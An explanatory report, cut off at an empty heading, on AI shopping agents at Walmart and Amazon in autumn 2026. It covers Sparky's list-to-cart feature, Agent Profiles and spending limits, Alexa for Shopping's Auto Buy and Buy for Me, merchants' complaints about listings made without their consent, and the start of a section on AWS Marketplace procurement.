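# AI shopping agents at Amazon and Walmart in November 2026: from recommending products to buying them

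## What is an AI shopping agent, and what changed in autumn 2026?

An AI shopping agent is software that searches for products, compares them, fills a cart or pays on someone's behalf. It is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and write language. In the autumn of 2026, Walmart and Amazon both gave such agents more to do. On 30 October, Walmart added a feature to Sparky, the agent in its app, on its website and in its stores, that turns a photo of a handwritten list into a shopping cart (Rijo, 2026, *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts*). On 19 November, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reported that companies could now give agents a budget to buy software on AWS Marketplace, the online catalogue of Amazon's cloud-computing division. Walmart is opening its shops to agents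 that other companies run, while Amazon blocks them, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026).

### Agents and chatbots

A chatbot answers questions, while an agent also acts. In an example from Ortutay (2026), *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, a chatbot helps draft a reply to an email, while an agent could in theory receive the message, work out an answer and send it. Most agents run in a loop. The language model processes the request and selects a first step, such as a search. The result goes back into the model, which selects the next step, and this repeats until the task is complete or a person has to step in. The main difference from ordinary automation is that nobody writes out the steps beforehand.

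In a shop, acting means changing something on the customer's behalf. A program that compares two brands of printer paper is giving advice. Putting one in the cart changes the customer's account, and placing the order spends the customer's money.

Companies use the word "agent" loosely. In October 2025, Walmart called Sparky a digital assistant (Walmart, 2025). A customer could name an occasion, such as a New Year's Eve party, and get a list of things to buy for it. A year later, the company's holiday announcement called the same product an AI shopping agent; much of that announcement appears in *Walmart's Sparky AI Shopping Agent Makes Holiday Magic Real* (Ohlemeier, 2026). Sparky had gained abilities in between, but the new name gives little idea of how much the software may do on its own.

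### Four stages of delegation

A better way to classify shopping agents is by what the shopper still has to do. Delegation has four stages: recommending, cart building, checkout with approval, and delegated purchase. Buying a box of printer paper can illustrate all four.

At the recommending stage, the shopper asks which paper suits an inkjet printer, and the software returns a few products with a summary of their reviews. The shopper picks one, decides how many boxes to buy, puts them in the cart, checks the address and pays. A poor recommendation does limited harm because the shopper makes every later decision. Walmart's Sparky was at this stage when it launched in 2025. Retail TouchPoints' *Walmart Introduces Gen AI-Powered Assistant in Mobile App* described an assistant that summarized reviews and made suggestions for particular occasions, so that a customer could check the weather at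 a beach and get ideas for what to wear there. Walmart was already planning for it to reorder household goods automatically and interpret images.

Cart building turns a request or a list into specific products in a cart, which a person still has to check out. The shopper now writes "printer paper" on a list and photographs it, and the software chooses the brand, sheet size and number of sheets. The shopper then reviews the cart, swaps or removes anything wrong, and pays. This leaves the shopper to check products instead of choosing them, which people tend to do less carefully. The software decides more when the list is vague. Rijo notes that when a line reads only "paper plates", Walmart's AI increasingly determines which product goes in the basket. Sparky's list feature belongs to this stage.

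With checkout under approval, a shopper might tell the agent to order more printer paper. The agent finds the product, fills the cart, enters the delivery details and sends the shopper a summary with the price. It places the order only if the shopper approves. Claude Duet, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, works this way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an app that keeps working while its user is away but checks with the user before acting on their behalf, and The Straits Times lists online purchases among the tasks it can do with approval.

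In a delegated purchase, the agent completes the order under permission the person gave in advance. The owner of a home office might let an agent reorder paper whenever the supply runs low, if the order costs less than $50. Nobody reviews the order before the agent places it. The person sets the rules beforehand, then checks the order history afterwards and returns anything that should not have come.

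At this last stage, an approval rule determines which purchases need a person's consent, and a spending limit caps what the agent may spend without asking. Walmart has built both into what it calls an Agent Profile, a separate identity for one agent inside a customer's account, with its own permissions and order history. Walmart announced the profiles on 21 October in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) and promised them for November. It compared the arrangement to adding an authorised user to a credit card, according to The Straits Times, and gave $50, $100 and $200 as example limits.

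The boundary between the last two stages is a setting that can change from one order to the next. Approval is the default in Walmart's design, and the company may ask for another confirmation even when an order falls within the limit, as EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) reported. An agent with the same permission could therefore buy the paper unassisted one month and need approval the next. Companies that buy through AWS Marketplace can choose whether to send every purchase to a person or let agents buy certain categories of product independently. Haranas (2026), in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software, Adds Credit Card Checkout*, wrote on 30 November that buying there no longer required a human buyer.

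Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, objected in Digital Commerce 360 to the idea that shoppers are handing control to a computer. He described agentic commerce (the trade's term for buying through agents) as a more sophisticated version of the repeat order. The comparison holds for the printer paper up to a point. A customer with a repeat order has fixed the product and the delivery interval, and the shop's computer only carries out the instruction. An agent with a spending limit may be able to switch brands when the usual one is out of stock, or buy a larger pack because the price per sheet is lower. The limit caps how much a bad choice can cost but doesn't improve the choice.

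An agent can pay without having the customer's card details. Walmart's rules prevent agents from seeing them, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). The agent places the order and Walmart charges the card already on file, so a faulty agent could order the wrong item but could not give the card number to another shop.

### The retailer's own agent and the outside agent

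The stages apply to any agent, whether a retailer or an outside company runs it. Sparky is Walmart's own agent, and Alexa for Shopping is Amazon's. An outside agent belongs to another company and shops at a retailer for its user. Examples are Meta's personal agent Muse and the assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity.

The retailer's own agent has better records but covers less of the market. Sparky can use the shopper's purchase history to fill in the brand of paper they bought last time, and it can check the stock at their usual store. But Rijo points out that a photo of a stain given to Google's visual search can lead to any retailer, while the same photo given to Sparky leads to a Walmart product.

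An outside agent can in principle compare the price of paper at several shops. It may also have information that no retailer holds. Claude Duet, for example, works across its user's connected apps and could find a colleague's message saying that the paper has run out. But an outside agent depends on the retailer for access, and it lacks the customer's purchase history unless the customer or the retailer supplies it. According to EconoTimes, Walmart has proposed a compromise in which an agent may be able to find a customer's familiar items without seeing the wider shopping history.

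Some outside agents operate with the retailer's agreement. Walmart agreed to sell through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and later through Google's Gemini. It describes its aim as a system of many agents in which customers keep their choice and retailers keep control of their shopping experience. Those two goals are much easier to reconcile when an outside agent operates on the retailer's terms than when it arrives unannounced.

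### Two routes into a shop

One way an agent can shop is through a browser, reading and clicking web pages made for people. To buy the paper, it opens the retailer's site, types into the search box, works out which parts of the results page are products and which are advertisements, clicks on a product, adds it to the cart and fills in the checkout form. Muse can work this way; Meta's launch announcement, which Ortutay quotes, mentions opening a browser and filling out forms.

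The big advantage of the browser route is that it needs no agreement with the shop, so the agent can use any site a person can until the owner blocks it. But a pop-up window or redesigned button that a person would barely notice can stop the agent or send it to the wrong page. Walmart says this way of using its site is slow and error-prone for automated programs. The company has an interest in saying so because it is promoting an alternative, but the claim is plausible, since even a simple order takes many steps.

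The alternative is a direct connection, in which the agent exchanges structured requests with the retailer's systems instead of using its web pages. The agent sends a query with separate fields for, say, the type of paper, the pack size and the delivery address. The retailer's computers return the matching products with their prices and stock levels, and the agent sends back an order in the same form. But the retailer has to build the connection first, and can then decide which agents may use it and what information they receive.

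Walmart calls its version the Agent Gateway. It lets assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse search for products and complete purchases at Walmart and its membership warehouse chain, Sam's Club, according to KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Access began as an invitation-only trial for companies and developers. Muse thus appears on both routes. The route depends on the purchase rather than the agent, so the same software may click through one shop's pages and send structured requests to another.

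The Gateway uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic created for connecting AI models to other systems. A company sets up an MCP server, a program that offers a defined set of operations, and any approved agent that follows the standard can use them without a custom connection. Walmart's operations include searching its online stock and buying on the user's behalf (Сизов, 2026, *Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent Gateway*).

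MCP is a general standard that works with databases and office software as well as shops. Google has developed a more specialised one, the Universal Commerce Protocol, with Walmart, Shopify, Etsy and Target. Like MCP, it lets agents deal directly with retailers' commerce systems. RetailWire reported that it also supports Walmart's partnership with Google, through which shoppers can add products they select in the chat to those already in their Walmart cart.

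### From Rufus to Claude Duet

The products that brought shopping agents to this point were released over about two years. The earlier ones were built for shopping, while those released from September 2026 onwards are general personal agents that handle shopping among many other tasks. Because of these general agents, whether to admit agents to their sites became a pressing question for retailers that autumn.

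- July 2024: Amazon opened Rufus, an assistant that answers questions about products, to all US shoppers.
- 2025: Walmart introduced Sparky in its app to summarise reviews and recommend products.
- October 2025: Walmart and OpenAI announced an agreement to sell Walmart's goods inside ChatGPT. Users would search for items in a conversation and pay there through a feature named Instant Checkout, according to The Decoder's *"Agentic commerce" is Walmart's new way*.
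- 8 September 2026: Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States. It draws up a plan for a task, such as finding a deal on a purchase, and carries it out once the user has authorised it, while a second agent, Sentinel, guards against actions that the user has not approved, as Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, described.
- September 2026: OpenAI launched Dots, a set of always-on agents.
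- 21 October 2026: Anthropic opened a waiting list for Claude Duet, which monitors a user's connected apps, takes on tasks in the background and can buy things online with the user's approval. The first places went to US subscribers on two of its paid plans. Walmart announced Agent Profiles and the Agent Gateway on the same day.

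## How does Walmart's Sparky turn a wish list into a cart?

Walmart introduced the list feature on 30 October 2026 in a company post titled "Sparky Makes Holiday Magic Real". For each line on the list, Sparky first looks for a product the shopper has bought before and checks whether their usual store has it in stock.

For the 2025 holidays, customers chose the products themselves. They saved gift ideas in the Walmart app, which sorted the list by aisle when they opened it in a store, according to Walmart. With the new feature, a customer can write "trash bags" and let the software choose the product.

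### Reading the list

Sparky accepts a photo of a handwritten list or a digital list exported from the Notes app. The exported list is already text, but with a photo the software has to recognise the letters, separate the items and work out whether a "2" before "candles" is a quantity or a stray mark.

Walmart has not explained how Sparky turns a wish list into a cart. Many language models can now transcribe the writing in an image, so Sparky probably uses one to read the list. A subheading in Ohlemeier's reprint of the announcement mentions "multi-model features", which is more likely a slip for "multimodal" than a reference to several models sharing the work. Walmart had promised in 2025 that Sparky would be multimodal, meaning it would understand text, images, audio and video, according to National Technology News' *Walmart launches agentic AI shopping assistant*.

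The announcement, as Ohlemeier reprints it, gives no error rate for handwriting and doesn't explain what happens when Sparky can't read a word. Sparky could guess, ask the shopper or skip the line. Skipping may be worst for shoppers, who would probably notice a wrong product in the cart sooner than a missing one. Some lists will be hard to read, since Walmart suggests using the feature on children's handwritten Christmas lists.

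### Matching each line to a product

Rijo quotes an example Walmart published of Sparky's reply to a list. The four-sentence reply is the best public evidence of how the matching works. Sparky writes that it has matched the list item by item and that the Glad trash bags the shopper bought before are out of stock. It also names the shopper's usual store, a Supercenter on Pleasant Crossing Boulevard in Rogers, and says it has recommended options for items the shopper hasn't bought before.

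The matching therefore has at least four parts:

1. Sparky finds products that fit the words on the line. Walmart hasn't described this search. Online shops commonly compare the words with product titles, or convert both into lists of numbers that lie close together when the meanings are similar. The second method can connect "bin liners" with "trash bags" although they have no word in common.
2. It checks the shopper's purchase history. If the line says "trash bags" and the shopper has bought Glad bags before, those become the likely match.
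3. It checks the stock at the shopper's usual store.
4. Where there is no earlier purchase to go by, it proposes a product of its own choosing.

The order of the second and third steps is an inference from the reply. If Sparky had begun with only the products in stock, it would have had no reason to mention the Glad bags. It seems to have picked them from the purchase history and then found that the store had run out.

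Purchase history is most useful for things a household buys repeatedly, such as detergent or coffee. It is much less useful for a wish list such as a child's Christmas list, which consists mostly of things the family does not own, so Sparky has to choose more of the products itself. For gifts, Sparky can also use what the shopper adds about the recipient. Ohlemeier's reprint mentions interests, hobbies, age range and budget.

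The stock check depends on the store's records, which can be wrong when goods are stolen, damaged or still in the back room. In June, PYMNTS's *The Era of Guessing What's on the Shelf Is Over* (2026) reported that Walmart was collecting store data it had never tracked before, to help Sparky predict what shoppers want.

### The $64.21 list

The list in Walmart's example had nine items totaling $64.21. The first, a set of 100 Christmas paper plates and napkins for $16.99, made up about a quarter of the total. The other eight averaged just under $6 each.

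When Sparky could not match the trash bags, it reported that the usual ones were unavailable, so the shopper knew to check that item. Sparky did not mention a replacement, so it is unclear whether the nine items include a different brand of bag or none.

In its reply, Sparky tells the shopper that it chose some products without any purchase history, but not which ones. A shopper who wanted to check only those products would have to recognise them in the list, unless the app marks them in some other way.

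Walmart chose this example for its own announcement, so it shows how the feature is meant to work but not how often Sparky misreads a line or picks something the shopper doesn't want. A fair test would need many real lists, including messy ones, and a count of the products shoppers removed or replaced before paying. Rijo notes that Walmart's post contains no usage figures.

### What "paper plates" leaves open

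When someone writes "paper plates", the software still has to choose a brand, size, number of plates, pattern and price. It also has to decide whether a set that includes napkins counts as a match.

If the list item behind the $16.99 set said only "paper plates", then Sparky added the Christmas pattern, the quantity and the napkins. It may have inferred the pattern from context, since its reply calls the list a holiday to-do list. That would be a sensible guess for someone planning a Christmas party, but someone who wanted plates for a garage workbench would have paid for a design they didn't need. A plain pack without napkins would probably have cost less.

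A more detailed line leaves less to guess. "50 plain white paper plates, under $5" specifies the quantity, colour and maximum price, although Walmart hasn't explained how closely Sparky follows such instructions. Most people don't write lists this way, because they write them for themselves and already know which plates they mean.

Past purchases can clarify a vague item on a list, but they also tend to preserve old habits. A shopper who once bought an expensive brand because the cheap one had sold out might get the expensive one again. Walmart hasn't disclosed whether Sparky gives more weight to recent or frequent purchases, or whether it looks for a cheaper equivalent.

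In September, Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, promised that neither its digital shelf labels nor its AI assistant would personalise prices using customers' personal information, shopping history or willingness to pay, according to Williams's *Walmart pledges digital price tags won’t personalize prices for shoppers* (2026). The pledge also rules out hiding lower-priced options, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Walmart Canada launches AI shopping assistant Sparky* (2026). It limits what Walmart may charge for a given pack of plates, but it does not oblige Sparky to put the cheapest pack in the cart, and purchase history can still influence which pack it selects. Walmart has not disclosed whether any of Sparky's picks are paid advertisements, though it was already showing sponsored prompts in the assistant by January, according to Market Realist's *Walmart is quietly looking to cash in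 on AI* (2026).

### What the shopper can change

The shopper can still change everything before paying. The announcement doesn't describe any editing tools, but an ordinary online cart lets a customer remove a product, change the quantity or search for a different product. Walmart's example shows the products as a shopping list with a total, while the company calls the result a ready-to-go cart. It is unclear whether the shopper has to press a button to move the products from the list to the cart.

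The choice of store also matters because stock varies between stores. Someone staying with relatives over Christmas might get a list built for their home store, including products that the store near their relatives doesn't have. Sparky's reply names the store, so the shopper has a chance to notice the mismatch.

To check a cart properly, shoppers have to compare it with the original list. Each product may look reasonable by itself, so a quick look won't reveal that Sparky missed a line or added one pack instead of three. The comparison takes about a minute for nine items and longer for forty, which is also when the feature saves the most typing.

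Walmart has a commercial reason to make filling a cart easy. In November, it reported that baskets were 40% larger when customers used Sparky (Best, 2026, *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals*).

### The other five additions

The October post added five more functions. Two of them also fill carts or change what goes into them.

**Recipes.** Sparky can write a recipe and load the ingredients into the cart. In 2025, Walmart described a more ambitious version in which asking "What's for dinner?" would produce a week of meal plans with the ingredients already in the cart, according to Chain Store Age. A recipe is in some ways easier to start from than a handwritten list, because it is already text and gives exact quantities. But the software has to convert those quantities into packs, such as a carton of cream for a recipe that calls for two tablespoons. Sparky also can't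 check what is already in the kitchen. Purchase history may show that the household bought flour in September, but not whether any is left.

A shopper can ask Sparky for healthier substitutes for ingredients in a favourite recipe, a feature that *Walmart ramps up Sparky features in time for the holidays* (Silberstein, 2026) lists separately from recipe writing. Neither Silberstein nor Rijo reports what standard Sparky uses for "healthier". The best substitute could differ for someone cutting down on salt and someone cutting down on sugar, so the shopper may need to specify.

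Shoppers can upload a photo of a problem, such as cranberry sauce on a tablecloth, or of an outfit they want to copy. In Walmart's example, someone uploads a photo of a knitted sweater and asks how to remove a hot chocolate stain. Sparky recommends a colour-safe spray and a gentle detergent, and warns the user to test the spray on a hidden spot because the red and green yarn could bleed. The user's message doesn't mention the colours, so Sparky must have identified them from the photo. It then shows a panel of stain removers, which Walmart says can arrive in as little as 30 minutes.

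Searching with a picture was already common elsewhere. According to Rijo, Google Lens, Google's visual search tool, handles nearly 20 billion searches a month, about a fifth of them related to shopping.

**Flashing shelf labels.** Shop to Light helps customers find a product in the store by making its electronic price label flash. It appeared in the Walmart app in October, and the new release added it to Sparky. In the app, a customer in the store searches for a product, gets the aisle number and scrolls down to the option that makes the label flash (Nunez, 2026, *Cuban TikToker Unveils a Handy Walmart Hack for Shoppers*). This is the only addition that helps people collect the goods themselves, and it could suit someone who has a list but prefers to walk round the store.

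Shoppers can also converse with Sparky in Spanish or French. Rijo describes this as available to US shoppers immediately, but Silberstein wrote a few days later that speech and text recognition in the two languages was still rolling out as Sparky expanded to Mexico and Canada.

### Can Sparky buy anything without the shopper?

The list feature only builds a cart. None of the six additions pays for an order or reorders goods unprompted. According to Rijo, each ends with a set of products that Sparky has picked.

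Walmart wants Sparky to do more, and its 2025 plans included booking services and automatic reordering. At a Morgan Stanley technology conference in 2026, a company speaker said that AI agents could put the things people buy every week "on autopilot", according to the transcript published by Walmart (2026). The speaker's examples were filling the fridge, restocking the pantry and replacing laundry detergent before it runs out. Walmart has also written that many of its AI tools are moving toward greater autonomy.

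Sparky's list feature already does some of what automatic reordering would require. It can find the detergent a household usually buys and check whether it is in stock, but the shopper starts the process by uploading a list. To reorder unprompted, Sparky would have to predict when the detergent was about to run out. It could estimate this from the dates of earlier orders, but the estimate would be wrong if the household had guests for a week or bought a bottle elsewhere.

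An automatic order would also need a rule for cases like the missing trash bags, because no person would be there to pick another brand or wait when the usual one is out of stock. The rule would have to specify in advance whether a substitute is acceptable and how much more it may cost. Walmart designed its Agent Profiles to hold permissions of this general kind.

### Where it is available

Customers in the United States could use the new functions by 5 November, when Silberstein reported on them. Sparky had been in the US app since June 2025, when Walmart's *The Future of Shopping Is Agentic. Meet Sparky* (2025) announced an "Ask Sparky" button that covered all product categories. According to the October announcement, Sparky was expanding to Canada, Mexico and Sam's Club members in the United States.

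Canadian shoppers got a more limited version of Sparky on 29 October, the day before the US announcement. *Walmart Brings Sparky AI Shopping Assistant to Canada* (Rivett, 2026) reports that it is available nationally in English and French, on Walmart's Canadian website and in its app. Shoppers can compare products and build a list in conversation, such as one for a holiday dinner within a set budget. Walmart planned to add image-based shopping and recipe ideas later, so at launch Canadians could describe a list to Sparky but probably could not photograph one. The announcement gives no date for Mexico.

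Voice is the least certain part of the release. The post says that customers can type, talk or share an image, but a footnote to "talk" says that Walmart expects to launch voice across the chain by the end of the year. As of early December, it was unclear how many customers could already speak to Sparky.

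## What can Amazon's own agents buy for household shoppers?

Amazon's agent for household shoppers, Alexa for Shopping, fills carts from lists, photos and past orders, as Sparky does, but it also places some orders. With Auto Buy, a shopper picks a product and a target price, and the agent orders it when the price falls that low. With Buy for Me, the agent uses another company's website to order goods that Amazon doesn't sell. Both features existed before autumn 2026, when Amazon mainly added shopping by text message and a long list of account chores the agent can do.

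### From Rufus to Alexa for Shopping

Alexa for Shopping is largely Rufus under a new name. Amazon made the change on 13 May 2026, when it folded Rufus into Alexa+, the newer AI version of its voice assistant (Axios, *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*, 2026). Rufus already ran on several language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and a custom model that draws on the product catalogue and customer reviews.

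The merger gave shoppers an assistant that shares its memory across devices. In one of Amazon's examples, someone discusses school science fair ideas with Alexa on an Echo speaker and chooses a homemade volcano. The next day the person asks the shopping app for supplies for "my science fair project", and the app suggests materials for a volcano. Shoppers can ask what the assistant knows about their family, pets or diet and correct it. This is worth doing occasionally because an outdated detail could affect suggestions on every device. Amazon's help page *About Alexa for Shopping* warns that the assistant may not always get things right.

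Any US customer with an Amazon account can use Alexa for Shopping free in the app or on the website, without an Echo or a paid Prime membership. More than 400 million customers used it in the year to 30 September, according to Amazon figures reported in EconoTimes' *Amazon Adds Text Ordering to Alexa for Shopping in U.S. Rollout* (2026).

Amazon added more than 100 functions to its Alexa for Shopping assistant on 29 October (Walk-Morris, 2026, *Amazon adds over 100 Alexa for Shopping functions*). Most are for managing an account, such as editing a baby registry, looking into an unrecognised charge or changing delivery instructions. A few affect later spending. For example, a customer can tell the assistant to skip the next delivery from Subscribe & Save, Amazon's repeat-order service, or to space deliveries three months apart.

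### How much each feature leaves to the shopper

The features fall at different points on the four stages of delegation, although they share one name and one chat window.

| Feature | What the shopper still does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, price history, price alerts | Picks the product and orders it | Recommending |
| Carts built from lists, recipes or past orders | Checks the cart and pays | Cart building |
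| Scheduled Actions that add goods to the cart | Checks the cart and pays | Cart building |
| Voice orders on an Echo Show | Tells Alexa to place the order | Checkout with approval |
| Buy for Me | Confirms the cost, address and card | Checkout with approval |
| Auto Buy | Sets the product and price in advance | Delegated purchase |

A voice order can come close to a delegated purchase. In an example from Amazon, a cook running low on flour asks Alexa to reorder the usual brand and add it to an upcoming delivery. The cook approves the order by asking for it, but Alexa chooses the flour based on past orders. If it picks the wrong bag, the cook may not notice until the delivery arrives.

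### Filling the cart

A shopper can ask for "my frequently ordered cleaning products", and the assistant searches past orders and adds the products to the cart. It can also handle a request that names no product, such as reordering everything the household used to make pumpkin pie. According to Amazon, it suggests alternatives when something is unavailable.

Amazon has its own version of Sparky's list feature. Alexa for Shopping transcribes an uploaded photo of a handwritten shopping list and adds the items to the cart. Both versions leave payment to the shopper. Sparky also uses purchase history and local stock, while Amazon says only that its assistant transcribes the list and matches items to products. Amazon's assistant uses past orders for other requests, so it may use them for lists too. Neither Amazon nor Walmart has published an error rate.

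With Scheduled Actions, a shopper describes a task once, such as restocking pet food every month, and the assistant adds the items to the cart each time. The task can include conditions. In one of Amazon's examples, the assistant adds a sunscreen to the cart only if its price drops to $10 and the customer hasn't bought it in the past two months. This is close to the automatic reordering that Walmart has planned for Sparky, but Amazon's customers still have to check out themselves.

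*Alexa for Shopping can now auto-buy items when prices drop* (Volvoikar, 2026) compares this with Subscribe & Save, which ships orders without asking. The extra approval step is a nuisance for some households, but it helps those who keep receiving detergent they don't need. It also lets the shopper catch a poor choice, which matters most when the instruction is vague, such as adding healthy snacks for children every month.

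Volvoikar also reports that the assistant's recommendations include sponsored products. Amazon says these appear only where relevant. It is unclear whether a paid placement can influence which snacks go into the cart.

### Buying at a target price

Auto Buy is the clearest example of an Amazon household feature that makes purchases for the shopper. It began in Rufus, and Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* describes a test of that version. The shopper opened a product's page and typed an instruction, such as to buy a set of dumbbells when the price fell to $25. Rufus then asked the shopper to confirm the price and tick a box labelled "Auto Buy".

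The software then checked the price every 30 minutes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*. When the price reached the target, Amazon placed the order using the customer's default card and address and sent a notification. The customer had 24 hours to cancel. If the price didn't reach the target, the request stayed active for up to six months.

Alexa for Shopping kept the feature. Volvoikar reported in May that it required a Prime membership and covered only goods that Amazon ships from its own warehouses. A user on the bargain-hunting forum Slickdeals listed narrower limits, which date from the Rufus version and may have changed: one unit of each item, no more than 200 active requests, and no coupons. When a product's page offers a coupon, an automatic order could therefore cost more than the same order placed by hand.

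With Auto Buy, the shopper picks the exact product and the software buys it once the price falls to a set level. With Scheduled Actions, the software may choose products such as snacks, but a person has to pay for them. So in the features that Amazon describes in most detail, the agent seldom both picks an unfamiliar product and pays for it unasked.

The main risks of Auto Buy are that it will buy something the shopper no longer needs or spend more in total than they expected. Someone who asked for a winter coat in October might have bought one elsewhere by the time the price falls in February. The target price caps each order, but neither Amazon's pages nor the reports on the feature mention a cap on total spending. Prices also tend to fall on the same few days, so a shopper with 30 open requests at about $50 each could end up with $1,500 of orders on Black Friday and a day to cancel the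 unwanted ones.

To set a useful target, a shopper needs to know the item's normal price. A seller can raise the price of headphones and then cut it, so a request to buy them at 30% off may not get a real discount. Alexa for Shopping therefore shows up to a year of price history, which Amazon (2026) recommends for checking Black Friday deals. A year is barely enough to compare prices with the previous Black Friday, the comparison most people would want. On Black Friday 2026, the previous one was 364 days earlier, and by the following Monday it had dropped out of the record.

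### Shopping by text message

On 6 November, Amazon began letting invited US customers text shopping requests to Alexa, and it planned to invite millions more in the following weeks. After an invited customer accepts the terms and links a phone number, the assistant appears as a contact called "Alexa Shopping", according to EconoTimes. Walmart had launched its own text-to-shop service in 2022 (James, 2026, *Amazon debuts text-to-shop AI agent feature*).

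A shopper can text a photo of a recipe, and the assistant adds all the ingredients to a cart. Amazon says the assistant searches, compares and puts together a result in the background, then sends a message when it has finished. The conversation carries over to the app and Echo devices, so a shopper can start a cart by text and check it on a larger screen.

The assistant can also complete purchases by text, according to Reuters' *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa* (2026). It is unclear whether the shopper always has to confirm the products and the total first, which would make this checkout with approval. A text confirmation may be a weak check, because a short message has less room than a cart page for pack sizes, sellers and delivery dates.

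Amazon updated its guide to AI tools for the 2026 holidays on 9 November, and the main addition was text shopping. The guide also promotes Update Me When, which monitors Amazon and the wider web and notifies the customer when, for example, a new Lego set comes out. That could help with a sold-out toy, but the customer still has to buy it. Most of the other tools in the guide, including Auto Buy and photo search, were already available before the season began.

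### How Buy for Me places an order

Amazon started testing Buy for Me in April 2025 with a limited number of brands. It belongs to a broader programme now called Shop Direct, which shows products from other shops among Amazon's search results. For most of these products, the shopper follows a link and buys from the other shop in the usual way. For some, Amazon's agent can place the order. Amazon's launch announcement describes these steps:

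1. The shopper searches in the Amazon app. Products from other shops appear in a separate part of the results, and the eligible ones carry a "Buy for Me" label.
2. Tapping one opens a product page inside the Amazon app that looks much like the page for something Amazon sells.
3. The shopper taps the Buy for Me button. A checkout page on Amazon shows the delivery address, taxes, shipping fees and payment method for the shopper to confirm.
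4. Amazon's agent goes through the checkout on the other shop's website. It supplies the customer's name, address and payment details, which Amazon encrypts.
5. The other shop confirms the order by email and delivers the goods. The customer can follow the order under a separate tab in the Amazon app.

The other shop also handles returns, exchanges and customer service. It doesn't get the customer's own email address, because Amazon forwards messages through a relay address, as EcomCrew's *Amazon’s “Buy for Me” Feature Draws Scrutiny From Independent Sellers* explains. Amazon says it cannot see the customer's other orders from that shop.

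Unlike an agent that shops at Walmart, Buy for Me has to pass on payment details, because the other shop takes the money.

Amazon's software is an outside agent when it buys from another shop, and it appears to do so through a browser. Amazon blocks agents such as Meta's Muse from its own store.

Buy for Me offered 65,000 products at launch and later more than half a million, according to Amazon. Shop Direct is far larger, with over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants in March 2026, the marketing news site PPC Land reported. In its holiday guide, Amazon suggests Shop Direct for gifts that Amazon doesn't stock.

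### Merchants who found themselves on Amazon

Some of those merchants had never agreed to take part. Around Christmas 2025, Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon, noticed a run of orders from email addresses that looked like gibberish and ended in "buyforme.amazon". Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that Amazon had copied her listings and was buying from her on its customers' behalf. Burzio didn't mind at first because she was making sales, but then customers began to complain. An experimental AI tool had generated the listings, which were sometimes wrong.

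Other merchants checked Amazon for their own products after Angie Chua of Bobo Design Studio posted an Instagram video about finding hers there. Amanda Stewart, founder of the children's clothing brand Mochi Kids, found 4,000 of her products on the site, according to The Decoder. Mochi Kids also stocks an independent brand that forbids its retailers to sell its products on Amazon. When that brand saw its products there, it contacted Mochi Kids, which had to assure it that the listing was not intentional, Modern Retail (2026) reported.

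A merchant quoted in Value Added Resource's *Amazon’s “Buy For Me” Agentic AI Sparks Backlash* was more worried about losing money. The merchant said chargebacks, in which a bank takes back a payment that the cardholder disputes, were more likely because Amazon had listed the products at a markup and used customers' cards on the merchant's site without a process for returns. The merchant put the total exposure at under $10,000. A critic quoted by EcommerceBytes accused Amazon's agents of inventing product details, showing outdated prices and selling goods that had long been out of stock.

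These individual accounts don't show how many of the 400,000 merchants had similar problems. But the complaint about returns follows from the design. Amazon leaves returns to the other shop, which works if the shop has agreed to handle them and knows what the customer saw. A shop that doesn't know about the listing may first learn of it when a customer wants to return something that Amazon described wrongly.

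Amazon replied that Shop Direct and Buy for Me were still in beta and gave brands more visibility. It said it checks prices and stock for Buy for Me listings and doesn't use AI to create the product images. According to EcomCrew, merchants could opt out by email and Amazon would remove them quickly. Amazon had written at the launch that brands could choose whether to take part, but in practice only merchants who had discovered they were already included could choose. Several merchants told Modern Retail that Amazon should have asked them first.

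On 11 March 2026, Amazon gave merchants a way to opt in by supplying a product feed, an automatically updated file of their goods and prices. Merchants can send the feed through Feedonomics, Salsify or CEDCommerce, which already send such files to other retailers. Amazon also promised a portal for submitting feeds directly. A feed should reduce errors in price and stock because the information comes from the merchant instead of from software reading the merchant's website.

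Reports differ on how much this changed. According to PPC Land, the feeds make merchants' consent the basis of the programme. But EcomCrew's *Amazon’s Shop Direct Expansion Catches Sellers Off Guard* reports that a growing number of independent sellers were still discovering they had been included without their knowledge. Both can be true, because a new way to sign up does not by itself help merchants whom Amazon has already listed without asking.

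## How does Amazon let AI agents buy for companies?

An AI agent can buy software, data and services on AWS Marketplace, the catalogue of Amazon Web Services (AWS), within a budget and approval rules that its company sets. It can have more freedom than Alexa for Shopping because it may both choose an unfamiliar product and pay for it. The November release covers only AWS Marketplace, not Amazon Business, Amazon's separate shop for office and industrial goods.

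### How a company buys software

Procurement is the process by which an organisation selects, approves and buys goods, software and services. Buying a piece of software usually takes these steps:

1. An employee requests a tool and describes what it has to do.
2. The employee or a professional buyer compares vendors and picks one.
3. The security team reviews how the vendor protects the data it will hold.
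4. Lawyers check the contract, and a manager approves the cost.
5. The company places the order. Many companies attach a purchase order number, which lets the finance department match the later invoice to the approval.

Companies tend to apply all of these checks to big contracts and far fewer to a $20 subscription. The checks mostly protect people other than the one who wants the tool. If a sales team signs up with a careless vendor, for example, the records of customers who had no part in the choice could leak.

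### AWS Marketplace and Amazon Business

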